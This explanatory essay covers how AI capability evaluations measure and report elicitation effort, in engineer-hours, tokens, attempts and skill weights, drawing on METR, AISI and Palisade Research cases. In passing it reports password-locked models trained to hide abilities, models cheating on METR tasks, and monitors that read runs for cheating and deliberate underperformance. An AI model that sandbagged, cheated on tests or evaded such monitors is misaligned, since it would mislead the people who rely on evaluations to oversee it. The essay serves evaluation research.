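# Units for measuring and reporting elicitation effort in AI evaluations

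## What is elicitation effort, and why does a test score depend on it?

In AI evaluation, elicitation is the work people do after a model's training to get it to show, in a test, abilities that it already has or that they can easily give it. Elicitation effort is the time, computation, data and money they spend on that work. An evaluation is a test made up of tasks and a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually a percentage. Some readers use the score to compare two models, and others use it to judge whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network. In both cases, the score depends on the model and on what the evaluators did to get it to perform. Some evaluators report this effort in hours, tokens, attempts or dollars, and others don't report it.

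Most of these models are large language models, programs that read a text and write a continuation. They read and write in tokens, which are word fragments. An English word averages a little more than one token.

### What evaluators do to a model

In some cybersecurity evaluations, a model passes a task by returning a secret string stored on a small, deliberately flawed web server. If an evaluator only pasted the task description into the model and read the reply, the model would almost certainly fail because it would have no way to access the server.

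*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists most of what the evaluator can try next. The easiest option is to rewrite the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start, to tell the model to plan ahead or break the task into parts. The evaluator can also supply tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter, or internet access. The software that connects these tools to the model is called a scaffold, or harness. It sends the task to the model, extracts the command from the model's reply, executes it, sends back the output, and repeats this loop until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. On long tasks, the scaffold also has to store or summarise earlier steps, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

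The evaluator can also let the model try the task ten times and keep the best answer, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

In fine-tuning, the evaluator changes the model's parameters by training it further on a fairly small set of examples, such as transcripts of similar break-ins that succeeded. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, asks for at least enough fine-tuning that the model follows instructions and uses tools properly, along with a scaffold that includes a command line and lets the model reason in writing before it acts.

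How much elicitation effort an evaluator should make depends on the purpose of the test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, says outside evaluators need only bring out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the question at hand, rather than look for the most it could ever do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the score should reflect about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It also says there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no natural stopping point.

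### Two readings of a failed task

If the model has its tools and scaffold and still doesn't find the secret string, it may be unable to exploit the flaw, or the evaluators may have failed to draw out an ability it has.

Researchers sometimes know that a low score understates a model's ability, because they trained the model to hide it. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models that were trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, they score badly on tasks they can do. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which means altering the model's internal activations while it runs, did not. An evaluator who had tried only steering would have underestimated the model's ability. The set-up is artificial, but the paper also notes numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of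 ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

An ordinary model has no password, so evaluators have to judge from the transcript whether better elicitation would have prevented a failure. METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily more elicitation would remove them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that works on all tasks, such as when the scaffold cut off the end of the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. In a third category, "tradeoffs", the fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry may make it careless on a short one.

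METR offered this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation. Its "real" category also covers more than the model's own limits. It includes failures caused by scaffolding that isn't sophisticated enough, where the right scaffold would take a lot of labour to find or build. Whether a failure counts as "real" therefore depends partly on how much work the evaluators were willing to do.

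A score also depends on the token budget, which is the largest number of tokens a model may use on a task. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model that AISI tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and could not have told from the score whether the models lacked skill or had run out of tokens.

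This is why people call a capability score a lower bound. A success shows that the model can do the task with this set-up, but a failure shows only that this much elicitation wasn't enough. Let S(e) be a model's score under elicitation set-up e, and let B be a limit on effort. The best score available within B is the maximum of S(e) over all set-ups that require no more effort than B. A team that stays within B has measured one of these scores, which can't exceed the maximum.

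The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, found a loophole in the scoring, or got lucky. The evaluators may also have tuned their prompts on the same tasks they later scored, in which case the result partly measures how well the prompts fit those tasks. To prevent this, evaluators split the tasks into a development set, which they may use to tune the set-up, and a held-out set, which they don't use until the final run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

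Sources differ on whether a test score is a lower or an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, argues that AI companies should publish the scores from their own tests as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions attached. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. I think the two views are compatible, because the upper bound rests on an extra premise. To get from "at least 38%" to "no more than 45%", somebody has to argue that further elicitation would add little. METR asks evaluators to state a premise of this kind by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Nobody can assess that declaration without knowing what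 the evaluators tried.

### Two teams, one model

Imagine two teams that test the same model on the same 100 tasks. Team A reports 38%. Team B reports 51%.

Part of the gap may be luck. If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 13-point gap is a little under two standard errors. Both teams used the same tasks, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap is luck.

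The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. The number of attempts alone could explain it, if Team A gave the model one attempt per task while Team B allowed ten and counted any success. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose success rate rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries at a problem, and to over 30% with a million. Readers would also want to know each team's token budget, whether it fine-tuned the model, how long it worked on the prompts and how many versions it tried. They would also want to know whether Team B wrote its scaffold or downloaded a good one, and whether it tuned anything on the 100 tasks. If the model refused some tasks, readers need to know whether Team A tried to address the refusals or just marked them as failures.

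Without such information, the two percentages do not really measure the same thing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion from psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing. They argue that a benchmark score is evidence of ability, never a direct measurement of it, and that what one infers from the score depends on assumptions that evaluators mostly leave unstated.

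A list of techniques only partly shows how much effort went into elicitation. "We fine-tuned the model" could mean an afternoon with 50 examples or a month with 50,000. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades a developer's policy that names fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, tools and set-ups with several cooperating models. The graders gave it 75% on this point, and the details they still wanted included the amount of computation used for fine-tuning.

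### Before the test and during it

There are two kinds of elicitation effort. Development effort is what a team spends once, before the final test, on prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Running effort is what it spends on every task during the final test, mainly inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers or acts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

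Kapoor and colleagues describe the same split as fixed and variable costs. The total effort is D + nr, where D is the development effort, r is the running effort per task and n is the number of tasks. This works only if D and r are in the same unit, and often they aren't. D may be mostly people's hours and r mostly tokens. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a study of AI systems that design other AI agents, plots the formula as questions solved against money spent. Each line starts at the cost of designing the agent, and its slope reflects the cost of each attempt.

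A team can trade one-time setup effort for effort repeated on every question. Kapoor and colleagues used DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for worked examples to put into a prompt, on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. By default, DSPy put up to eight examples into every prompt, which the model had to process again for each question. The researchers instead searched for settings that kept accuracy high while using few tokens. This reduced the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy, and the larger initial cost paid for itself after 1,350 questions.

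Kapoor and colleagues point out that for a product people use millions of times, running costs far exceed all other costs. An evaluation is much smaller, so development can easily make up most of the total. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 30 development tasks, at a million tokens per task. That takes 600 million tokens before the final test begins. The final test, on 100 tasks at the same rate, takes another 100 million. If the team reports only the final run, it leaves out six sevenths of its tokens and all of its people's time.

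### Effort and improvement

All of these quantities measure what a team put into elicitation. Evaluators also describe elicitation by how much it improved performance. AISI, for example, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That factor is called the compute-equivalent gain, and evaluators can't use it to calculate how many hours or tokens the techniques took.

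The amount of effort put into elicitation doesn't reliably predict how much the score will rise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate published agents with a simple strategy of asking the model again if its code fails the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. One of the agents, LATS, cost over 50 times more than this strategy, and even the most accurate published agent did not do significantly better. On the other hand, a programmer who notices that the scaffold is cutting off the instructions may fix it in minutes and raise the score sharply. Google DeepMind's paper uses the term "quality-weighted elicitation effort", which acknowledges that some people achieve more with an hour or a token than others do, but the input units available to evaluators are all unweighted counts.

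| Unit | What it counts | Who can observe it | Once or per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | Human work on elicitation, summed over people | The team, if it keeps time records | Once |
| Iterations | Cycles of changing the set-up, testing it and looking at the result | The team; outsiders if it publishes its development logs | Once |
| Training examples | Examples in the fine-tuning data | The team; also the model's provider, if the fine-tuning runs on its servers | Once |
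| Tokens | Word fragments that the model reads and writes | The team, the provider and anyone with the logs | Per task in the final test; once for development runs |
| Attempts | Complete tries at a task | The team and anyone with the logs | Per task |
| Dollars | Spending on wages, computation and data | The team; outsiders can estimate the computing part from token counts and list prices | Both |
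| Training compute | Improvement, as the equivalent increase in training compute | Anyone with scores from comparable models of different training compute | Neither (an output) |

Who can observe a unit depends a good deal on what the software records automatically. Evaluation logs normally include token counts, so a team that keeps its logs can add up the tokens long afterward. AISI printed the budget, 2.5 million tokens, in the caption of a May 2026 chart of models' performance on cyber tasks. The logs don't normally include hours of human work, so somebody has to write those down at the time.

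## What do engineer-hours measure?

Engineer-hours measure the total time people spend on elicitation. If three people each spend 20 hours on prompts and scaffolds, the total is 60 engineer-hours, whether they finish in three days or three months. The total ignores differences in skill, and the hard part of calculating it is deciding which hours to count.

### Which hours count

Writing prompts and scaffold code clearly counts as elicitation, but much of the remaining work is harder to classify. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read every final-test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. If 60 of 100 runs fall short and each takes 20 minutes to read, the reading takes 20 hours. During development, reading transcripts is elicitation because it shows the team what to change next. After the final test, it looks more like scoring. But METR also lets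 evaluators deal with easily fixable failures at that stage by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the run by hand, or counting it as a success. These options can lead to the same score with very different amounts of work.

Time spent fixing bugs is similarly hard to classify. A bug may be in the scaffold, in the task (such as a missing file or a wrong scoring rule) or in the machines that run the test. A team could count scaffold repairs as elicitation and other repairs as part of the general work of running evaluations, but any of these bugs can lower a score.

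In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes half the time. Reviewers read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautions that reviewing only failures biases the estimate upward, and removing the same tasks raised the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5 by about as much. Still, the time reviewers spent reading led to a 28% change in the result, and a team that defines elicitation narrowly would not count that time.

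Hours spent on elicitation are harder to separate from hours spent on scoring when the model cheats. In its June 2026 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and considered neither number robust. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Rewriting a prompt to discourage cheating is elicitation, while reading transcripts to catch it is scoring, and the same person may do both in one afternoon without recording how long each took.

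Building task environments is mostly test construction, so it shouldn't count as elicitation, but adapting an environment so that a model can use it probably should. Evaluators may reuse that adaptation for years. If it took 1,000 hours and served ten models, a team could assign 100 hours to each evaluation or all 1,000 to the first. Domain experts' hours also need to be divided, since a biologist who suggests better prompts is helping with elicitation, while one who grades answers is not.

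Engineer-hours also depend on whether a team counts time spent waiting for runs to finish. Suppose that in each tuning cycle, an engineer spends one hour changing the set-up, waits five hours for the development tasks to run, and spends six hours reading the results. Ten cycles contain 70 hours of work and 50 hours of waiting. A team that logs active work reports 70 hours, while a team that counts the time of everyone assigned to the project reports up to 120. If the engineer works on something else during the runs, 70 is the better figure. If the runs keep crashing and somebody has to watch them, some of the waiting also counts as work.

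### A staffing statement, worked through

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and illustrate it with invented passages from a developer's report. In one of them, a core elicitation team of 6 full-time researchers works over 8 weeks. Outside specialists add 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and domain experts add 40 hours checking the approach. At 40 hours a week, the total is

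6 × 8 × 40 + 120 + 40 = 2,080 engineer-hours.

The researchers' share, 1,920 of those hours, is based on a 40-hour week. With 35-hour weeks the total falls to 1,840, and with 50-hour weeks it rises to 2,560. "Full-time" is ambiguous, because it may describe the researchers' contracts rather than their work on this project. If they spent half of each 40-hour week on elicitation, the total would be 1,120.

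In the invented text elsewhere in the same standard, an internal red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spends 240 hours over six weeks looking for ways around the model's safeguards. A safety team spends 12 more hours on one test that the model often refused to answer. The total rises from 2,080 hours to 2,332 if these people are all separate from the core team, but doesn't change if the core team's time already includes their work.

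A reader also can't tell how the hours were split among tests. The core team worked on all the in-house evaluations. If there were ten, the average would be about 200 hours each, but the team could have spent 1,000 hours on a difficult agent task and 20 on a multiple-choice quiz. Only the 12 hours are reported for a particular test. The example text describes checking transcripts, scoring, scaffolds and tool connections as well as trying out prompts, but gives no hours for any of them, so the share spent on repairs is unknown. The invented developer also tested several versions of its model and may have spent most of the effort on one.

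Under any of these readings, the statement still means that the team did far more than spend an afternoon on prompts. It is much weaker evidence that the team worked hard on the one test a reader cares about.

### Person-time and calendar time

Outside evaluators often state how many days they had with a model before its release, which is calendar time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such statements up to April 2026. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so entries that rely on the list alone are less certain. Of the organisations in the table, Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

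| Model | Outside evaluator | Time stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access one week before release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
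| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks of evaluation | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

Even days are not a consistent unit. For o3, OpenAI wrote that the work spanned 15 days and METR wrote that it took three weeks. Both may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. The length of access can also differ from the time spent working. According to miclchen, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before release and spent three of them on the evaluation.

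To convert days into engineer-hours, a reader needs to know how many people worked and how many hours a day each of them worked. Three people working full-time for 20 days put in 480 hours at eight hours a day, and so do 20 people in three days. AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore represent more labour than a small team's month. To convert a headcount, a reader needs to know how long each person worked. miclchen notes that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts. Seventy experts would have put in 560 hours if each worked one day, or 8,400 if they all worked full-time for three weeks.

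METR published an unusually detailed timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It got an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the later version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Apart from results that clearly concern the early version, everything in the final report dates from after the bug notice. Of the two weeks of evaluation, only about three working days fell between the notice and the preliminary report. METR gives no headcount or hours, so the timeline doesn't show how much labour went into the runs it had to repeat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the access and information OpenAI provided, but not its own days or hours of work.

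Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, don't specify a headcount but assume that an evaluator's staffing is constant, so that longer access means more expert hours. This assumption is reasonable when one organisation is choosing between one week of access and four, but not when comparing two organisations, or one organisation before and after it has hired people.

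Calendar time matters separately from engineer-hours, though, so an evaluator can't necessarily make up for a short testing window by assigning more people. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tools, because they lack the time to design new methods, build scaffolds for the model or repeat failed tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. After testing o3, METR said that it had worked in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation effort to give higher scores, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported.

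### Can more people replace more time?

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months often aren't interchangeable. Managers plan in "man-months" because a project's cost grows with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress doesn't. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide the task and don't need to talk to one another, as when they pick cotton. In programming, some steps have to wait for others, and training newcomers takes up the time of people who already know the work. A team of n people also has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may have to coordinate, which is 15 pairs for six people and 66 for twelve. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

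Part of elicitation is like picking cotton. Six people can read six piles of transcripts, and teams working on unrelated tests hardly need to meet. Tuning a single set-up is different, because each change depends on what the last run showed. Take the ten cycles from before, with one hour for the change, five for the run and six for the reading. If n people share the reading and nothing else speeds up, the elapsed time in hours is

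T = 10 × (1 + 5 + 6/n).

One person finishes in 120 hours, two in 90 and six in 70. No team, however large, can finish in under 60. The active work is 70 engineer-hours in every case, not counting the time people spend explaining to each other what they read. If all six people are on the project for the full 70 hours, the team pays for 420 engineer-hours to get 70 engineer-hours of active work.

The same limit applies to the 1,920 core hours in the STREAM example. Forty-eight people could supply them in one week, but if a cycle takes two working days, they could complete only two cycles in sequence. Spreading the same hours over eight weeks would leave room for 20 cycles, and so more opportunities to learn from a result.

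Brooks's argument is weaker for elicitation in that alternative prompts and scaffolds don't have to fit together, whereas programmers building an operating system must coordinate so that its parts do. Six engineers can each develop a set-up separately, and the team keeps whichever scores best on the development set. That uses a large team quite well if the main difficulty is finding one good idea among many, and less well if reaching a good set-up takes ten rounds of correction. An experiment that gave teams of different sizes the same total hours could show which situation is more common.

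Adding engineers doesn't shorten some delays. Extra engineers at METR in the first week of November couldn't have prevented a bug in the version that OpenAI supplied. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. More people might have helped there, depending on how much of the work they could have done in parallel.

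### When AI agents do the work

Evaluators can increasingly give some of this labour to AI models. When METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating, a monitor built on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those. At an assumed 20 minutes per run, people would have needed about 128 hours to read every run, but needed only 9 to read the flagged ones. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating cases from other models at a similar rate of false alarms, so using it probably reduced accuracy only slightly. A GPT-5 monitor was less reliable at detecting deliberate underperformance. It had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples, and all seven runs it flagged this time were false alarms.

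An agent can also take over the tuning by reading the failed runs, editing the prompt or scaffold and starting the next run. If an agent does this in the ten-cycle example and a person spends one hour per cycle checking it, human work falls from 70 hours to 10. If each cycle produces 30 transcripts of a million tokens each, the development runs use 300 million tokens whoever does the tuning, and the agent needs at least another 300 million to read every transcript once. The automated team could arrive at the same prompt as the manual team, but it would report a seventh as much effort in engineer-hours and at least twice as much in tokens.

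The change also weakens the link between engineer-hours and calendar time. An agent can start new cycles overnight, so ten hours of supervision spread over two weeks might cover many more cycles than ten hours of manual tuning could. If the team counts only the hours spent on this evaluation, the total also leaves out the work of building the agent.

Automated research agents also improve a program by repeatedly changing and testing it, and research on them gives an idea of how many tokens this work uses. *AIM* (2026) compares five such systems. On a task named after FlashAttention, a fast method for one step of a language model's computation, the paper's own system made about 1,740 model calls per run and read 90 million tokens. The system with the lowest usage made 83 calls and read half a million tokens. The paper's usage table lists calls, tokens and scores but not people's hours, so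 it can't be used to work out how much human work each system replaced.

That 180-fold range makes it hard to convert an agent's tokens back into engineer-hours. The invented example implies 5 million extra tokens for each human hour saved, but a different agent could need far fewer or many times more. A team could instead estimate how long a person would have taken to do the agent's work. METR does something similar for its test tasks, mostly by timing human contractors as they complete them. Using this method for elicitation would mean paying people to do at least a sample of the work the agent was meant to save them.

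## How much does the skill of the person doing the elicitation matter?

Google DeepMind's phrase "quality-weighted elicitation effort" gives some people's hours more weight than others'. It comes up once in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in a rule under which a developer would put more of this weighted effort into a test than an attacker would put into misuse. The paper calls the rule probably too conservative and doesn't define the weight. The simplest way to write the quantity is

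E = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the number of hours that person i spends on elicitation and qᵢ is that person's quality weight. If every weight is 1, E is just the number of engineer-hours.

### Why one result can't reveal the weight

Suppose a team reports 100 engineer-hours and a score of 51%. That result could come from a skilled team with a mediocre model or a clumsy team with an excellent one. To tell these apart, somebody has to give several elicitors the same model, tasks and starting set-up. One elicitor can then serve as the reference, with a weight of 1. Anyone else's weight is the hours the reference elicitor needs to reach a given score, divided by the hours that person needs.

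Even then, a single weight may not be enough, because an elicitor's weight can change with the target score. Suppose the reference elicitor reaches 40% after 10 hours, 50% after 40 hours and 55% after 160 hours. A second elicitor reaches 50% after 20 hours, which gives her a weight of 2. If she also needs 160 hours to reach 55%, her weight at that score is only 1. If she reaches 60% and the reference elicitor never does, her weight at 60% has no finite value. The reference elicitor spends three times as many hours on the last five points as on the first 50, so a small gap in scores can reflect a large gap in skill. Anyone may also find a good prompt on the first day by luck, so a reliable weight would need several projects per person.

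No published study appears to have assigned elicitors at random to the same model and tasks. Most evidence on elicitation comes from teams that retried a published benchmark and from two hacking competitions.

### Second attempts at published scores

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, retried the InterCode-CTF benchmark in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). It consists of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in the "capture the flag" (CTF) format, in which players look for hidden strings. The benchmark's creators had solved 40 of the 100 tasks with GPT-4, Google DeepMind had solved 24 of 81 with Gemini 1.0, and the builders of an agent called EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100. The Palisade team solved 81 of 85 (95%) with well-known techniques and up to five attempts per task.

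The jump from 29% to 95% doesn't measure skill alone, because the models, the number of attempts and the tasks also changed. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. If all of EnIGMA's 72 successes were among the remaining 85 tasks, it would have scored 85% on those, and Palisade's lead would shrink from 23 points to 10.

The paper also compares two set-ups with the same main model. In the starting set-up, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in up to ten. In the finished agent, with GPT-4o doing all the planning and acting, it solved 79 in up to five attempts. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, say the work took five weeks. They also describe the benchmark creators' 40% as a GPT-4o score, but the 2024 paper attributes it to the older GPT-4, so the rise from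 40% isn't a same-model comparison.

The rise from 43 to 79 is one team's improvement over its own starting set-up, and it is probably somewhat inflated because the team looked for faults on the same 85 tasks that it scored. Some answers may also have been in the training data, since an agent told to submit flags without solving anything got nine right. But memorised answers would also have helped the starting set-up, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

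Much of the work was fairly mundane. The team saw in the logs that agents were finding a flag and then running out of turns before they could submit it, so it raised the limit. It also installed software packages that the model kept trying to use. The researchers then changed one part of the finished agent at a time. The agent solved 8 fewer tasks with the old way of reading the model's commands, 4 fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and 3 fewer without the extra packages. The team credits its largest improvement to ReAct, a published prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action.

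Both Palisade papers cite an earlier case in which Google's Project Zero security team retried two parts of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, raising scores from 5% to 100% on one part and from 24% to 76% on the other. Google DeepMind's paper describes this as an improvement of "up to 20x", which is correct for the first part, but the second improved by a factor of about three. Such a ratio depends heavily on how low the first team's score was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had measured.

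Cases like these probably exaggerate the usual difference between teams, because a second team usually has more reason to write a paper when it triples a published score than when it gets the same score or a lower one.

### Seven agents on the same 20 tasks

Competitions avoid part of this problem because competition results also include the teams that do badly. In March 2025, Palisade ran an AI track at two capture-the-flag events. Seven agents tried the 20 challenges in the first event, and four agents from two teams tried the 62 challenges in the second.

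| Agent | First event (of 20) | Second event (of 62) | Stated development work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours on its own scaffold |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – | 17 hours, starting from EnIGMA and Claude Code |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 5 | Off-the-shelf coding agent with prompts for these contests |
| FCT | 19 | – | Not stated |
| Cyagent | 18 | – | Not stated |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – | Not stated |
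| Palisade, ReAct&Plan | 14 | 2 | The agent from the 2024 paper |
| Palisade, Aider | – | 3 | Not stated |

CAI's developers spent 29 times as many hours as Imperturbable's, and both agents solved 19 challenges. That ratio doesn't measure how much more productive Imperturbable's hours were. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges and none solved all 20, so the event couldn't separate the best agents from the good ones. Imperturbable's 17 hours also leave out the work that other people had put into EnIGMA and Claude Code. CAI was faster, so it placed 20th on the overall leaderboard, while Imperturbable placed 33rd. At the second event, CAI solved 20 challenges and no Palisade agent solved more than 5. Some of CAI's 500 hours may have gone into abilities that the first event didn't test, but Imperturbable didn't enter the second, so nobody knows how it would have done.

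The second event has a tenfold spread, and Petrov and Volkov explain much of it. Palisade scored low largely because about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and it hadn't designed its scaffold for that. ReAct&Plan, which had scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, solved 70% of the challenges at the first event and 3% at the second. A weight based on its builders' first result would have badly overestimated their last one.

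The teams weren't a random sample, either. Palisade invited nine startups that work on AI hacking, but none took part, and several of the entrants volunteered. The paper doesn't name the underlying model for most of the agents, so some of the spread may be due to the models rather than the people.

### The argument over programmers

Software researchers have argued about a similar question since the 1960s. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) reported an experiment with 12 professional programmers who had seven years' experience on average. Each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other "offline", handing in each run and waiting two hours for the output. The algebra program took the slowest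 programmer 170 hours to debug and the fastest 6, a 28-to-1 ratio that became famous.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that the 28:1 ratio mixed people who had worked under different conditions. The experimenters had counted the offline programmers' waiting time as working time, so the ratio partly compares two computer systems. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had written in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and two of them were the slowest of all. Without them the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. Dickey had already pointed out in *Programmer variability* (1981) that only 8 of the 12 knew the recommended programming language beforehand, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience with time-sharing computers as the other.

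Prechelt also objected to comparing the best person with the worst, because that ratio tends to grow as more people take part. He preferred to split a group into a faster and a slower half and compare their medians. In data from 614 people working on 61 tasks, the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half. The slowest quarter usually took 2 to 3 times as long as the fastest quarter. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) shows that in another of Prechelt's datasets, the Java programmers' times differ 17-fold between the extremes but only 2.55-fold between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

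The claim that programmers differ tenfold in productivity is still disputed. Construx's *Origins of 10X* defends it while conceding flaws in the 1968 study. Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarises an article from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that attributes much of the variation to a few very poor performers and to day-to-day variation in each person's productivity. If that is right, a weight assigned to a person's skill would partly reflect noise.

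If a factor of 2 applied to elicitation, 2,080 hours from slower elicitors would be worth about 1,040 hours from faster ones. That difference is about as large as the uncertainty in how many hours the team in the STREAM example worked. The gap between whole teams might be smaller. In Prechelt's data, the standard deviation of people's times is about half the mean. If six people with independent abilities each did a sixth of the work, the standard deviation of their total time would be about 0.5/√6, or 20%, of the mean. But colleagues share tools and habits, so their abilities aren't independent.

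There are also reasons to expect a larger factor. Prechelt's subjects were mostly computer science students with similar training, and he warns that working programmers may differ more from one another. His subjects also differed more on programming tasks, which are probably the closest to building a scaffold, than on the other tasks.

In most of these experiments, programmers debugged until the program worked, so differences in ability showed up as differences in time. The exception in Prechelt's data is code review, where times varied little. He suggests that reviewers can stop whenever they like, so their ability affects how many faults they find rather than how long they take. Elicitation is more like review, because the team stops when it runs out of time or ideas. If two teams both report 200 hours, any difference in their skill will affect their scores, where a reader can't separate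 it from other causes.

### Which skills, and what a report could record

Sackman and colleagues gave their subjects a written test of basic programming knowledge. Trainees' scores were related to their class grades, but experienced programmers' scores had no detectable relation to their performance. The researchers suggested that general skill matters most at first and that more specialised skills replace it with experience. With so few subjects this was only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to doubt that a general credential or a number of years is much use for judging an elicitor's skill.

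AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject and their access to computing power. The first two are skills, and evaluators need them too. In a hacking test, subject knowledge means knowing which tools an expert would use, such as the program Palisade installed for breaking a common type of encryption. In a biology test, it also includes recognising that a plausible answer is wrong. Agent engineering covers matters such as turn limits, timeouts, memory and network access, and most of the faults Palisade fixed were of this kind.

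AISI also describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models, so knowing the particular model family is a separate skill. In Palisade's starting set-up, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in one attempt, while the newer GPT-4o solved only 26. An evaluator stopping there would have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking. Imperturbable's developer spent much of the 17 hours on the model's habits, such as guessing the flag from the wording of the task or choosing a strategy before inspecting the files.

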